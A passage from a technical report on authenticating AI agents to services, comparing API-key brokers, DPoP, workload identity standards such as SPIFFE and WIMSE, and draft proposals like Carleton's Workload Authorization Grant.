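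The company can't complete step 5 alone if another company runs the payments service and the service accepts only static keys. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that many MCP tools ask users for API keys because the services behind them don't support OAuth. The company can put a broker between the agent and such a service. The agent authenticates to the broker with a key-bound token, and the broker adds the API key to the request. This keeps the API key off the agent's machine, though a thief who breaks into the broker can still copy it. Ganesan's design also allows for such a broker, but actions taken through it get at most AL1, the design's second-lowest level of assurance.

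Astrix offers a smaller improvement, a free program that fetches the API key from a secure store when an MCP server starts and passes it to the server as an environment variable. This keeps the key out of configuration files, but the key is still a bearer credential, so malicious code that can read the server's environment can copy and use it.

Missing library support can hold back the use of DPoP. Developers usually leave logins to a library, and if theirs doesn't support DPoP, they have to write the code for step 4 themselves, including handling challenges and retries. *feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support*, a February 2026 proposal by the contributor nypdmax, would add DPoP to MCP's Python library. Developers may be reluctant to build on such code while the MCP extension can still change.

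Besides ending mutual TLS connections, gateways can interfere with the messages DPoP relies on. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, describes its author's MCP server, which runs on a hosting platform that renames the `WWW-Authenticate` header in replies, with no way to turn this off. Agents could still find the login server by other means, but they no longer received the header's hint about which permission they lacked. Services that use DPoP challenges put their error message in the same header, so an agent behind such a gateway might not recognize that it has to sign a new proof, in which case the payment would fail.

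Step 2 is harder on a developer's laptop than on a company's server. Before SPIRE issues a credential, it can check which cloud account a server belongs to or which container a program runs in. A laptop often has no comparable system to verify the agent, which typically runs under the developer's own account. NIST adds that agents on local machines make it hard to keep a central register and make people more likely to store static credentials in files. The company could register a key in the laptop's hardware while the developer is logged in, but someone would have to do this for every laptop, including replacements.

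**Competing drafts.** The company also has to choose a type of proof that both the agent and the service support. Besides the mechanisms described earlier, it could consider an eBay engineer's proposal, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), which would put tokens and proof in a single signed envelope. The envelope would also work over connections that don't use HTTP, such as message queues, and an agent could change its key without interrupting its work.

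Choosing the wrong protection can mean rework, because drafts change. An agent written in July 2026 to send Workload Proof Tokens would have needed an update in August, when the proof moved to the `Authorization` header. This change also created a conflict with MCP, which requires a bearer token in that header. An agent with a Workload Identity Token could instead use HTTP Message Signatures, which have their own headers. For a service that already accepts OAuth tokens, DPoP is the safest choice today because its standard is finished.

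### Ordinary workloads or a new kind of credential

Engineers disagree about whether agents need a new kind of credential. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that happens to consult a language model. They warn that many groups are inventing identity systems for agents without knowing about earlier work, which risks duplicated effort and systems that can't work together. Companies already have software that issues and renews short-lived credentials for programs, and agents can use it too. MCP's maintainers also chose to adopt existing standards, and API Evangelist praises them for "refusing to invent" new ones.

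Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity for AI has to be designed from first principles. An agent can respond differently to the same input, anyone with its model's weights can run many copies of it, and it may remember nothing from one session to the next. A workload credential shows that a trusted process is running, but not what it will do next. Even so, they consider WIMSE and SPIFFE the most mature option for authentication, and the only one of the standards they reviewed that is ready for production.

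Agents do behave unpredictably, but that is a problem for every credential, including any new kind designed for agents. It justifies checking each action, but it doesn't justify replacing workload credentials.

Ganesan objects that workload identity systems don't represent the person who approved the agent's work and don't suit laptops. Ganesan proposes a mandate, signed by a person, to supply the missing approval. However, the design runs on top of MCP, OAuth and DPoP, so it is closer to the workload view than its new type of credential suggests.

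Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, observes that on platforms hosting many agents, users create agents for individual projects or chat channels but usually aren't allowed to set up credentials for them at other services. In practice, all the agents share one credential, so the services can't tell them apart. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and doesn't represent the company's position.

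In Carleton's proposal, a customer's administrator configures each service once to trust the platform's issuer. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, and the agent's software exchanges it for an access token. A new agent can start work immediately, without anyone registering it at the service. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. In the draft's example, a statement lasts five minutes, so if the access token lasts an hour, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes.

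This solves the problem of shared credentials, but credentials can still be copied. The statement is a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can exchange it for a token within those five minutes. Carleton lists proof of possession as an open task. If each agent had its own key, the platform could name that key in the statement. But some platforms may run many agents in one process. Separate keys would add little protection there, because malicious code in that process could probably use all of them.

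JSON Web Tokens can carry extra fields with facts about an agent, such as who approved its task, but these fields restrict the agent only where the services have agreed on what they mean. The invoice agent runs on the company's own server and does a fixed job, so an ordinary workload credential with narrow permissions is probably enough. A coding assistant on a laptop acts for one person and takes on a new task every hour, so it has a greater need for a record of who approved what.
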